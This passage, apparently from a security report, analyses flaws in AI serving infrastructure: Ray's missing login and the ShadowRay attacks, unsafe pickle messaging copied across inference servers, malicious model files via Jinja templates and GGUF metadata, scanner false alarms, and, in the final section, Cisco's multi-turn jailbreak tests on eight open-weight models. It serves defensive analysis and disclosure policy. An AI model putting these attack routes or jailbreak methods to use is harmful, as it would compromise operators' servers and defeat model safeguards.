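The people who classify flaws do not agree on whether the missing login is a vulnerability either. NewMaxx lists it as "Not a CVE; documented behavior", but the record for CVE-2026-5757 includes "Missing Authentication for Critical Function" among its weaknesses, next to the memory errors. If the missing login is part of that vulnerability, the size check in 0.17.1 cannot have fixed all of it. The CVE for Ray is disputed because of a similar disagreement.

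A scanner can flag an open server even when no CVE has been assigned, so operators don't have to wait for an answer. One scanner vendor already lists a vLLM server without authentication as a separate finding.

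## Ray, vLLM and interfaces meant for trusted networks

Ray is a free framework that spreads AI work, such as training and serving models, across a group of machines called a cluster. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, expects operators to keep the cluster on a network that only trusted people and programs can reach. Until November 2025, the dashboard used to control Ray had no built-in login, so anyone who could reach it could run any program on the cluster by submitting it as a job.

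A stranger who reaches an exposed Ray server gets control of the machines, while one who reaches an exposed Ollama server mostly gets free use of a model. Researchers obtained an identifier for Ray's missing login, CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale disputes that it describes a flaw.

### Anyscale's argument and the finders' argument

The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing login and two other problems to Anyscale on 28 August 2023 and set a 90-day deadline. Around the same time, researcher Bryce Bearchell sent similar reports to a bug bounty platform run by Protect AI. The platform closed them because Anyscale said the behaviour was by design.

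Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray exists to run the code people send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard already has permission to run code, and a bug that lets them do so gives them nothing new. In its view, the security boundary is therefore the edge of the network around the cluster. Anyscale applied the same reasoning to four other flaws reported that autumn, which it fixed but called bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It wrote that the missing login was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". It had not added one because it feared that users would trust the login too much and neglect network security.

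This is close to the security-impact test that Valkey's maintainers use. It works for a small team whose members trust each other, but less well where some people should be able to see the dashboard without being able to run anything. Bishop Fox pointed out that even with Ray's optional mode for checking the identity of connecting machines switched on, an administrator could not give somebody read-only access. On Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines also had broad default permissions over the customer's other machines and stored files, so an intruder might be able to reach beyond the cluster.

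Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* adds that many ready-made setup files made the dashboard listen on every network interface, and that Ray's Kubernetes guide encouraged this. A firewall may still block outsiders, but an operator who copied the recommended file and had no firewall was following one part of the instructions while breaking another.

"Insecure default" is probably the best label, because a fresh installation of Ray had no login and the operator had to supply the protection from outside. Anyscale documented this, so it can reasonably object to the word "vulnerability".

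A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, further weakens Anyscale's position because it affected people who had kept Ray private. If a developer running Ray on their own computer visited a malicious website in Firefox or Safari, the site could send commands to Ray through the browser, which was already inside the trusted network. Ray's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes it to the longstanding decision not to require a login. OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) links to CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which suggests that attackers have exploited the flaw.

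### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters. The oldest trace was from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and almost three months before the CVE was published. Most of the attackers were mining cryptocurrency. The clusters also held database passwords, payment credentials and Hugging Face tokens that could have let an intruder replace published models. Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power the attackers might have had access to were worth almost a billion dollars, a figure that does not measure losses.

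TechTarget reported at the time that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. But Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* acknowledges that Oligo had told the company it had evidence of attacks, so the earlier statement may have referred only to reports from users. Anyscale called the affected clusters "misconfigured" and released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. The tool can miss a port that a firewall redirects, and it can't detect whether an open port requires a login.

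*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second, larger campaign that may have begun in September 2024 and was still running in November 2025. The attackers kept their malicious code on GitLab and moved to GitHub when GitLab removed it. They limited their cryptocurrency miners to about 60 per cent of a machine's processors to avoid notice, and shut down miners that rival groups had installed.

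Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in their first study. (The same article also gives the figure as 230,000.) Some of these were honeypots, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

They also write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". That supports Anyscale's account of how the attacks work, but not its remedy of telling operators to secure their networks. If operators still break a safety rule on this scale two years after public warnings, the maintainer has good reason to stop relying on it.

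### Anyscale adds a login

Anyscale promised a login in November 2023 and delivered it two years later. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that every machine and user of a cluster now shares a secret token, and Ray drops requests without it. Saglam describes the feature as "opt-out", but in version 2.52.0 operators had to switch it on. A May 2026 copy of Ray's *Token Authentication* still gives "disabled" as the default.

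VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVEs, treated this as a new flaw. Its *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classifies it as an insecure default. The company issued CVE-2025-34351 on 26 November 2025 and withdrew it by 2 December at MITRE's request. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the assignment "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the older CVE.

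The second reason is stronger. If the vendor's security model is decisive, CVE-2023-48022 should be withdrawn too, but it is still published. The case also wouldn't be clear under the CVE Program's expanded guidance on insecure defaults, because Ray's default was well documented but allowed direct exploitation.

According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for every cluster. From then on, operators who don't want authentication have to disable it explicitly, and Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. NewReleases' *github ray-project/ray ray-2.56.1* dates version 2.56.1 to July 2026, so many clusters in use will predate the change. Their operators need to turn on token authentication themselves or upgrade.

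Ray's security page describes the authentication token as an extra layer, not a substitute for a controlled network. Tokens don't expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted over ordinary HTTP, where an eavesdropper could copy one. Companies that package Ray can enforce network controls for their customers. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its OpenShift AI platform that isolates Ray clusters by default.

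### How a disputed CVE drops out of scans

Many scanners ignored CVEs tagged "disputed", according to Oligo. OSV, a vulnerability database that Google runs and many scanners rely on, had no entry for CVE-2023-48022 when Oligo looked in early 2024. A security team could therefore scan a cluster that attackers were already using and get a clean result.

OSV has two entries for the flaw, with different lists of affected versions. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) comes from the official record, which names only the two versions that Bishop Fox tested. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) comes from GitHub's database and covers every version up to 2.49.2. GitHub listed the flaw in November 2023 but did not review the entry until 30 September 2025. The next release changed nothing about the login, so the range probably ends at 2.49.2 because that was the newest release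 at the time.

| Ray version | Login | Match in the entry from the official record | Match in GitHub's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Other versions up to 2.49.2 | None | No | Yes |
| Later versions before 2.52.0 | None | No | No |
| 2.52.0 until the default changed | Available, but off | No | No |

A scanner that matches version numbers will also flag an old cluster on a well-isolated network, where the danger is small. A more useful check would test, from outside the trusted network, whether the dashboard responds and then whether it accepts a request without a token.

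Other fields in the official record are unreliable too. In MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), CISA's assessment lists exploitation as only a proof of concept, although CISA last updated it in June 2024, after Oligo had published evidence of attacks. CISA also classified the weakness as server-side request forgery, which is a different flaw in Ray. That error may have started with Bishop Fox's original post, which accidentally swapped the two flaws' CVE numbers and was corrected on 4 December 2023.

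### An unsafe function in six projects

Ray is designed to run code it receives over the network. Inference servers pass messages between their processes and machines, but those messages are supposed to carry only data. In 2024, Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications on Meta's models, could run code hidden in such a message.

Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. One of ZeroMQ's Python functions receives a message and immediately unpacks it with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle can contain instructions that run during unpacking. Llama Stack did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server. Meta switched to JSON, a format that holds only data.

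Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports nearly the same code in five other projects. The faulty file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. The copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM. Oligo first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack, but vLLM's developers may have made the same mistake independently, so the evidence doesn't establish The Hacker News's claim that Meta's flaw was the root cause of the others.

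| Project | CVE | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in October 2024, in version 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Not repaired in the old V0 engine; the V1 engine, which lacks the flaw, replaced it as the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in version 0.18.2, which checks that each message comes from someone with the right key |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed in June 2025 with a safer message format |
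| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | Unpatched as of November 2025 |

vLLM's developers moved users to V1 and left the V0 code unchanged, which Oligo counts as a fix and The Hacker News does not. The developers later removed V0, so the flaw remains only in older releases. Operators of SGLang or Sarathi-Serve should assume the flaw is still there until the maintainers say which version repairs it. Sarathi-Serve is a research framework and may never get a patch.

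These maintainers also expected the connections to be private, so they could have used Anyscale's defence, but most of them fixed the code instead. Unlike Ray, whose purpose is to run the code it is sent, an inference server can stop running code from its messages without losing any features. When a maintainer can remove the danger without removing a feature, the flaw should be called a "vulnerability", even if the operator should also have isolated the network.

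Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which it says clearly belonged to inference servers. Because the scan detected ZeroMQ, which all kinds of software use, the figure is not a count of vulnerable AI deployments.

### Why one flaw scored 6.3 and 9.3

The Hacker News reports a score of 6.3 (medium) for the Llama Stack flaw and says the security company Snyk scored it 9.3 (critical). It doesn't give the ratings used to calculate either score, but the CVSS formulas narrow down what they could have been.

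Changing the CVSS version moves Ray's score by half a point, which can't account for a gap of three points. CISA scored the missing login 9.8 under version 3.1, and VulnCheck scored practically the same behaviour 9.3 under version 4.0. Both assumed that anyone on the network could take full control of the server without an account. Snyk's 9.3 is therefore probably a version 4.0 score with the same assumptions, and it would have been 9.8 under version 3.1.

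The rest has to come from different assumptions. Under version 3.1, the formula gives these scores for an easy attack that needs no help from a user:

| Who can attack | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can reach the server over a network | Full control | 9.8 |
| Only someone on the same local network | Full control | 8.8 |
| Only someone on the same local network who also has a basic account | Full control | 8.0 |
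| Anyone on a network who has a basic account | Limited | 6.3 |

Treating the connection as private lowers the score, but not as far as 6.3. The scorer probably also rated the damage as limited. That rating is hard to defend for a flaw that lets an attacker run any code, unless the scorer expected the server to run in a tightly restricted container.

The 9.3 score is realistic for operators whose connection was "exposed over the network", the condition Oligo gave for the attack. An operator with a properly isolated network can treat the flaw as less urgent, though an intruder who reaches that network by another route could still use it.

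The scores for the copies also vary. The Hacker News lists 8.0 for vLLM and 8.8 for TensorRT-LLM, while Oligo gives 9.3 for TensorRT-LLM. An operator who runs several of these servers would do better to check who can reach each one than to patch them in order of score.

### What vLLM leaves to the network

vLLM can split a large model over several machines. vLLM's security guide warns that the traffic between these machines is unencrypted and that they accept connections from anywhere without checks. It tells operators to put them on a dedicated, isolated network. This behaviour comes partly from PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath, whose developers left out authorisation for the sake of speed.

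An operator who connects those machines to the internet has therefore misconfigured vLLM, and a report that only points out the missing encryption is unlikely to produce a patch. vLLM's *Security Policy* refers reporters to the guide for the project's assumptions. In the policy, the team asks for private reports and says it considers common defaults and uses when rating severity, so a flaw that exists only in an unusual setup can rate lower than one that affects everybody.

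However, the team does accept some problems on the internal network as vulnerabilities, as it did in May 2025 with CVE-2025-47277. This flaw was in an optional way of sharing a model's working memory between machines. Operators could specify a private network address for this traffic, but vLLM listened on all of the machine's addresses anyway. Operators who had followed the guide were exposed without knowing it, and only the maintainers could fix the flaw. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) notes that the feature was experimental and that Red Hat's products did not enable multi-machine deployments by default.

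Flaws in the interface that ordinary users reach are easier to classify. vLLM can fetch an image or video from a web address that a user supplies, but it did not properly restrict those addresses, so a user could make the server request pages from the company's internal network. OSV's *vLLM is vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) through MediaConnector class* (2025) records a score of 7.1. Isolating vLLM's machines from outsiders would not have prevented this, because the request comes from someone allowed to use the server.

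### Disclosing a flaw that several vendors share

When a flaw affects one project, the finder writes to its maintainer and agrees on a disclosure date, but if others have copied the code, the finder first has to work out who they are. Oligo could search public projects for the same function and for comments that named the original, but not the private copies that companies keep. Copies in which a developer had renamed or rewritten parts of the code would also be harder to find.

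Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of AI flaw reports rarely share them, so the finder usually has to write to each affected developer. But eight of the 12 reporting schemes they reviewed coordinate with other organisations, so a finder with a long list of vendors may save time by starting with a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

vLLM's own arrangements for early warning don't solve the problem either. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that the project would tell some organisations about flaws before publication. At the time, only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. They ship vLLM to their users and need time to prepare packages. The maintainers of SGLang and Max Server had copied vLLM's code into their own products and would not have qualified on that basis.

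Agreeing on one date is difficult because vendors work at different speeds. Meta fixed Llama Stack 16 days after Oligo's report. vLLM responded by moving its users to a different engine, a much larger change. If every project waits for the slowest, users of the fastest go without a fix that already exists. Waiting for Sarathi-Serve might have delayed that fix indefinitely.

If each project publishes its fix when it is ready, the first fix shows attackers what to look for in the others. Oligo published its analysis of Llama Stack in January 2025, naming the unsafe function. vLLM and NVIDIA addressed their copies in May. For about four months, anyone who read the analysis could have searched other public projects for the same function, as Oligo was doing. There is no public evidence that an attacker did.

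Oligo would have done better to search for copies before it published the details. It could have withheld the function's name for a fixed period, perhaps the usual 90 days, while Meta released its fix with a plain warning to upgrade. That would have given only partial protection, since Meta's change was public.

In November 2025, Oligo described the whole pattern and named the two projects without complete fixes. By then, secrecy would have done little to protect users, because more than a year had passed since Meta's fix and SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged the problem. Users of those two projects had no CVE to look up, so Oligo's article was the most likely way for them to learn that they needed to restrict access to their servers.

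## Model files that run code, and harmless files flagged as attacks

Restricting access to an inference server keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop an operator from downloading a malicious model file. In April 2026, CERT/CC published CVE-2026-5760, a flaw in SGLang that an attacker can exploit through such a file. Once the operator has loaded it, a normal request from a legitimate user can trigger the attacker's code.

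Researchers who look for such flaws also make demonstration files, and some upload them to Hugging Face. Scanners flag these files along with real attacks, so the number of flagged files can't be read as the number of attacks.

### What a model file contains besides numbers

Older model files often store their weights as a Python pickle, the same format that made messages unsafe in vLLM and Llama Stack. Code in such a file can run before anyone sends the model a prompt. PyTorch's loading function has a safer mode, `weights_only=True`, which is meant to accept only the kinds of data that weights need and has been the default since version 2.6.

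Many models also come with a chat template, a short text the server uses to arrange the system prompt and conversation into the model's input. Developers usually write these templates in Jinja, a small language with loops, conditions and access to Python objects. If the server doesn't sandbox the template, it can call Python functions that run commands.

A file can also do damage without containing any code. GGUF files begin with fields that give the number and length of the items that follow, and a loader that accepts a false value can malfunction. In *LIMA*, a study for the security conference WOOT 2026, Sen, Longoria and Liu give an example from Ollama. The program reads the length of a piece of text as a positive number, then converts it to a type that can also hold negative numbers, which turns a huge length negative. The negative length passes Ollama's check that the text fits in the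 available space, and the server crashes when it tries to use the value.

Ollama's loader is written in Go, which stops the program at that point. llama.cpp uses C and C++, where a similar mistake can overwrite memory and sometimes let an attacker run code. Debian's *llama.cpp* (2025) describes one such flaw, CVE-2025-49847, in which an oversized entry in the model's vocabulary got past a length check. The memory leak in Ollama also came from a size that the loader didn't check.

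Safetensors, a newer format for weights, avoids the danger of unpacking a pickle because it holds only arrays of numbers and some descriptive text. But switching the weights to safetensors doesn't make the chat template any safer, since the template is usually in a separate file. A model's repository may also include Python code needed to run the model. Nor does safetensors guarantee that the program reading the file is free of errors, or that the numbers are what the publisher claims. The SGLang attack used GGUF, which also contains no pickle.

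### SGLang and an error from 2024

The SGLang flaw closely resembles CVE-2024-34359, which researchers disclosed in May 2024. The earlier flaw affected llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the package took the chat template from the model file and processed it in Jinja without a sandbox. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-34359* lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. The fix was to use Jinja's built-in sandbox.

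SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query, had the same flaw. An attacker publishes a GGUF model file containing a malicious template, and the victim downloads the file and loads it in SGLang. The next time someone uses the reranking function, SGLang processes the template and runs the code in it with the server's permissions.

CERT/CC warns that servers reachable from untrusted networks are at the highest risk. A private server isn't safe either, because the malicious content is in the file and the request can come from the operator's own application.

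Stuart Beck reported the flaw. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC, which published its note on 20 April without a patch and recommended the Jinja sandbox. According to *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated page from the security company Wiz, the maintainers merged a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760*, the official record, links to the same code change, which makes this more credible. But it identifies the affected software only by a single revision ID, "8f3097e", so scanners that compare release numbers cannot use it to detect affected versions.

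Wiz gives the SGLang flaw a score of 9.8, although somebody has to load the attacker's file. Counting that step as user interaction would lower the score to 8.8. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) records 8.8 for a PyTorch flaw that also requires the victim to load a file. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection in Model* (2024) also counts user interaction, but gives 9.6 because the scorer assumed that the damage would spread beyond the vulnerable program. An operator who loads only models from a few known publishers can reasonably treat the SGLang flaw as less urgent than 9.8 suggests.

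It is still a vulnerability, because a fresh installation had it and the maintainers could fix it without removing a feature. A sandboxed template can still arrange a conversation. The Hacker News (2026) reports that vLLM also fixed a flaw in its template handling, with a score of 6.5, in late 2025. Developers of other inference servers had two years of warning about this kind of error, and their maintainers could check with a quick search whether they use Jinja without the sandbox.

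### Sixty known flaws and seven new ones

To find out how common attacks through model files are, Sen and colleagues searched the National Vulnerability Database for four popular programs and checked each result by hand. They found 60 flaws: 25 in vLLM, 15 each in llama.cpp and Ollama, and five in LocalAI, another program for running models on one's own hardware. Each of the three researchers classified every flaw independently, and then they settled their disagreements. They also built test environments that reproduce 58 of the 60.

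Of the 60 flaws, 25 (42 per cent) involve a malicious model file or a malicious model registry, the server from which the program downloads models:

| Effect | Flaws | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors while reading a file | 11 | llama.cpp |
| Crashes caused by false metadata | 7 | Ollama |
| Access to files or login tokens through the registry | 4 | Ollama |
| Code execution through templates or pickles | 3 | vLLM and llama.cpp |

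The 42 per cent is a share of published CVEs, so it depends on where researchers have looked and which reports the maintainers accept. It doesn't measure how often attackers use model files. The study also excludes flaws that maintainers fixed without announcing them.

The researchers then wrote 18 test payloads based on the known flaws, 13 of them GGUF files, and ran 33 tests on the four programs in about four minutes. The tests found 13 known flaws that the researchers describe as still unpatched in recent releases, but this number is doubtful. Nine of the 13 were in vLLM 0.8.3, which came out in April 2025, while the llama.cpp and Ollama versions were from early 2026. Later versions of vLLM may well have fixed those nine. Another three were model-file flaws in LocalAI, although the researchers' own count of published CVEs includes none of that type for LocalAI.

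The tests also found seven flaws that the researchers believe are new:

| Program | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | GGUF file with a false text length | Crash |
| Ollama | GGUF file with a false item count | Crash |
| llama.cpp | Output grammar with 50,000 nested brackets | Crash |
| llama.cpp | Data description with 5,000 nested objects | Crash |
| LocalAI | Model configuration that names a program to start | Runs the attacker's commands |
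| LocalAI | Model configuration with a malicious template | Reveals the server's environment variables, which may include keys |
| LocalAI | GGUF file that claims over four billion metadata entries | Runs out of memory and stops |

Only three of the seven flaws require a crafted GGUF file. The study counts four as model-file flaws, apparently by including one of the LocalAI configurations. The two llama.cpp crashes come from a user's request and have nothing to do with the model.

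The most serious finding is that a LocalAI configuration can start a program. LocalAI doesn't require an API key by default, so anyone who can reach a standard installation can import a configuration and have the server run the program. LocalAI's maintainers could argue that the setting is meant to start programs, because it launches tools for the model. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray. But the maintainers could keep the feature and restrict it to administrators, which is a good reason to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

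Sen and colleagues reported all seven to the maintainers, and none had a fix when the paper was written. Until the maintainers confirm them, these are zero-days only in the loose sense. The evidence is still better than a count of crashes, because the researchers tested complete servers in containers and describe the faulty code.

### Cyera's reports to llama.cpp

llama.cpp matters beyond its own users because Ollama, LM Studio and many other programs have used it as their engine. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten flaws that they found in it for Cyera, the company behind the "Bleeding Llama" report. When they checked on 1 June 2026, five of the ten had no fix.

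One of the file-related flaws is in the code that restores a saved conversation state, and others are in the handling of GGUF metadata. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639*, a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a related flaw in llama.cpp's sample code for Android. The code crashes if the model file is malicious or incomplete, so an interrupted download could cause a crash without any attacker.

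An attacker can exploit the two highest-scoring flaws without a model file. llama.cpp's server has an optional setting that unloads the model after a period without requests. If a request arrives at the wrong moment, the server may keep using memory it has already released. Tokarev and Itach put their own data in that memory about once in 100 attempts. They did not go on to run code, although the published score of 8.1 assumes that a successful attacker gains full control. Operators can avoid both flaws by leaving the setting off.

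The Android sample has a similar timing flaw, which the researchers did exploit to run code. llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in December 2025, but Tokarev and Itach consider this only a partial fix. Dozens of projects had copied the old code, and each has to replace it separately. This flaw's number, CVE-2026-70640, is outside the range Cyera gives for its ten CVEs, so the full count is probably higher than ten.

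Cyera sent its first report in July 2025. llama.cpp's maintainers closed several reports without a fix, including the one about the unloading setting. MITRE, which had also left the Ollama report unanswered, assigned no identifiers despite months of follow-up. The researchers then turned to VulnCheck, which reserved the ten CVEs on 7 May 2026. On 7 August, the researchers published their account with their own patches for the five unfixed flaws. Operators who can build llama.cpp themselves could apply those patches, but people who use it inside a desktop app have to wait for the app's developer.

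### When is a crafted file outside the limits?

llama.cpp's maintainers may have considered some of Cyera's reports outside the project's scope. In January 2026, ngxson (2026), in *security*, a change to the project's policy, narrowed what it counts as a vulnerability. In a copy from early 2026, llama.cpp's security policy tells users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and says that nothing covered by its advice on safe use counts as a vulnerability. It also excludes the server's web page, experimental features and denial-of-service bugs in the server.

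The rest of the policy suggests a narrower reading than the literal one, which would exclude every malicious model file. The project accepts reports about the code that reads GGUF files, which would make little sense if a malicious file could never reveal a vulnerability. The project's past conduct also supports the narrower reading, since its developers fixed a memory error in the GGUF loader, CVE-2025-53630, that Debian's *llama.cpp* (2025) records.

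The policy is also ambiguous about the server. It accepts reports about the server's code but tells users not to run the server on an untrusted network, as does an earlier copy, llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md*. A flaw might be out of scope if only a stranger on the internet could exploit it, but it would be harder to dismiss if a colleague on a company network could.

PyTorch's limit is clearer because it depends on a setting. The *SECURITY.md* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is like running untrusted code. A pickle that runs code in the old loading mode is therefore behaving as documented. In 2025, however, a researcher showed that a file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. The report, reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, notes that PyTorch's documentation called this mode safe. PyTorch's developers accepted the flaw as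 CVE-2025-32434, and OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) lists version 2.6.0 as the fix. The memory error with the score of 8.8, published in January 2026, affects the same mode.

Hugging Face's Transformers, a Python library for loading and running models, also has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether it runs Python code from a model's repository. The setting is off by default, and the user must turn it on for the code to run.

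| Project | Probably outside the limits | Probably a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | An untrusted model gives harmful answers | A false length in a GGUF file corrupts memory |
| PyTorch | A pickle runs code in the old loading mode | A file runs code with `weights_only=True` |
| Transformers | A repository's code runs after the user has allowed it | A repository's code runs without that permission |

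A crafted file reveals a vulnerability if it can do something that the project has told users it can't do, or that a reasonable user wouldn't expect a data file to do. A general instruction to isolate untrusted models shouldn't change that. People who use llama.cpp through a desktop app have probably never seen its policy, and few of them will run the app in a sandbox. A sandbox also protects only what is outside it, so if several users share a server inside one, a malicious file could still read their conversations.

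Crashes are harder to judge. *llama.cpp / GGML — Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, a page on Hugging Face, presents a 96-byte file labeled as containing 500 billion numbers. llama.cpp tries to reserve about two terabytes of memory, fails and shuts down. Someone who loads the file on a laptop can delete it and restart the program without losing anything. A company that loads its customers' files could lose its service for everybody, because the surrounding software can't intercept the shutdown. The uploader concedes that reviewers might see the shutdown as intentional. llama.cpp should probably return an error instead, but the case for a CVE is much stronger against a hosted service that one customer can take down.

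The CVE system has not settled the question either. A similar forced shutdown in the GGUF reader has an identifier, *CVE-2026-52131*, but Debian lists its own packages as "undetermined".

llama.cpp's arrangements for receiving reports have also changed. The policy from early 2026 asked finders to report privately and allow at least 90 days for a fix. It explained that volunteers maintain the project, required a working demonstration and refused reports written entirely by AI. By July, the project was apparently sending reporters to its public issue list. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, writes that he filed his finding publicly because the security instructions asked him to. His flaw concerned the web page, which was already out of scope for private reports, but the Hugging Face page quotes a broader notice, "Emails will be ignored",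 and says that private reporting is disabled.

Volunteers may have good reason to stop handling private reports, given the volume that Valkey's maintainers describe. But if they stop, someone who finds a dangerous model file has to publish it, keep quiet or find an intermediary such as CERT/CC. An intermediary is the best choice for a flaw that lets a file run code. For a simple crash, a public issue with a proposed fix is probably fine.

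### Test payloads on Hugging Face

The 96-byte file is a test payload, as its page explains. The uploader names the affected code, describes the effect, says that the crash does not corrupt memory and asks people not to use the file on systems they don't own. The uploader also left out a second crash after finding that it occurred only in a demonstration program. But the page's status line reads "Preparing for Huntr submission", which means the file was public before Huntr, a bug bounty platform, received the report.

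Other files are harder to classify. The Hacker News reported on two Hugging Face repositories whose models evaded the platform's safeguards and contained a reverse shell, code that connects to a fixed address and lets whoever controls that address run commands on the victim's machine. The article describes them as more likely a proof of concept than an active attack, but loading either one could still have given someone else control of the user's computer. "Proof of concept" describes the author's presumed purpose, and an analyst has to establish separately what the file does.

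The best evidence of whether a file is a test or an attack is its code, which an analyst can extract and read without loading the model. A test payload typically prints a message, creates an empty file or crashes the program. Sen and colleagues demonstrated the LocalAI flaw by creating an empty file. Code that collects passwords, downloads another program or hides its purpose suggests an attack. A connection to an outside address is also suspicious, although some researchers use one to confirm that their code ran. The analyst can then check the repository for signs that the uploader wants people to load the file, as an attacker would, such as a name that imitates a popular model or a description of a working model when the file contains hardly any weights.

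A label can't prove that a file is harmless, since an attacker can write "for testing only" as easily as a researcher can. But it gives the analyst a claim to check against the code, and it warns users who might otherwise load the file. The page for the 96-byte file recorded ten downloads in a month but didn't show whether they came from reviewers, scanners or people looking for a model. A careful uploader would also put the warning in the file name, because a file can be copied without its page. Publishing only the script that makes the file, or restricting access until the maintainers have fixed the flaw, would be safer still.

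### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms if malicious files are rare. Suppose a platform holds 1,000,000 model files, of which 100 are malicious. If its scanner catches 95 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others, it will flag 95 malicious files and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
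|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | About 5,095 | About 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms (1.9 per cent) are real. A news report that counted every flagged file as malicious would overstate the number of attacks about fiftyfold.

An alarm is still informative. A file picked at random has a 0.01 per cent chance of being malicious, and a flagged file is nearly 190 times as likely to be malicious. A user should therefore not use a flagged file until somebody has examined it. At ten minutes per file, the platform would need about 850 hours to examine every flagged file and find the 95 attacks.

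Even if the scanner found all 100 attacks, still only 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent instead would raise that share to 16 per cent. Test payloads complicate the calculation because they often do contain the dangerous-looking code that the scanner reports. Counting them as false alarms makes the scanner look worse than it is, while counting them as malicious makes the platform look more dangerous than it is. A separate category for confirmed test payloads would avoid both errors.

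The five missed files matter as well, and attackers who study the scanner can get more files past it. The Hacker News' *PyTorch* reports that in December 2025 researchers disclosed three critical flaws in Picklescan, a free tool that checks pickle files. The flaws allowed malicious models to pass as safe. The CVE Program's exclusion for imperfect detectors doesn't cover specific errors like these, which Picklescan's maintainer can fix. Users who load unfamiliar pickles still need the safer loading mode and a sandbox, because a scanner that reports nothing may have missed an attack.

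## When a model's failure rate counts as a vulnerability

Researchers also scan models by sending them harmful prompts and counting how many they answer. The resulting failure rate describes a whole deployment under one test, so it depends on the prompts, the judge that scored the replies and the settings of whoever ran the model, as well as on the weights. News coverage and security reports often call a model "vulnerable" when this rate is high. To draw a conclusion about the weights, however, researchers have to show that the result holds when the other factors change.

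Even a valid result may not be a vulnerability in the software sense. The CVE Program excludes behaviour with no security impact, and a model that answers a question it should have refused has not necessarily given anyone unauthorised access to a system. Such a finding is usually better called a "flaw report".

### Cisco's test of eight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai. They focused mainly on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. They sent each model 1,024 standalone prompts from Cisco's private collection. In a second test, another AI model held conversations of about five to ten turns with each target and adapted its messages to the replies. It pursued 96 harmful aims, using five strategies for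 each.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversations that succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

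Chang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that attacks over several turns succeed 2 to 10 times as often as single prompts, but the ratios in their data range from about 1.7 to 8.5. On average, single prompts succeed 13.1 per cent of the time and attacks over several turns succeed 64.2 per cent of the time.

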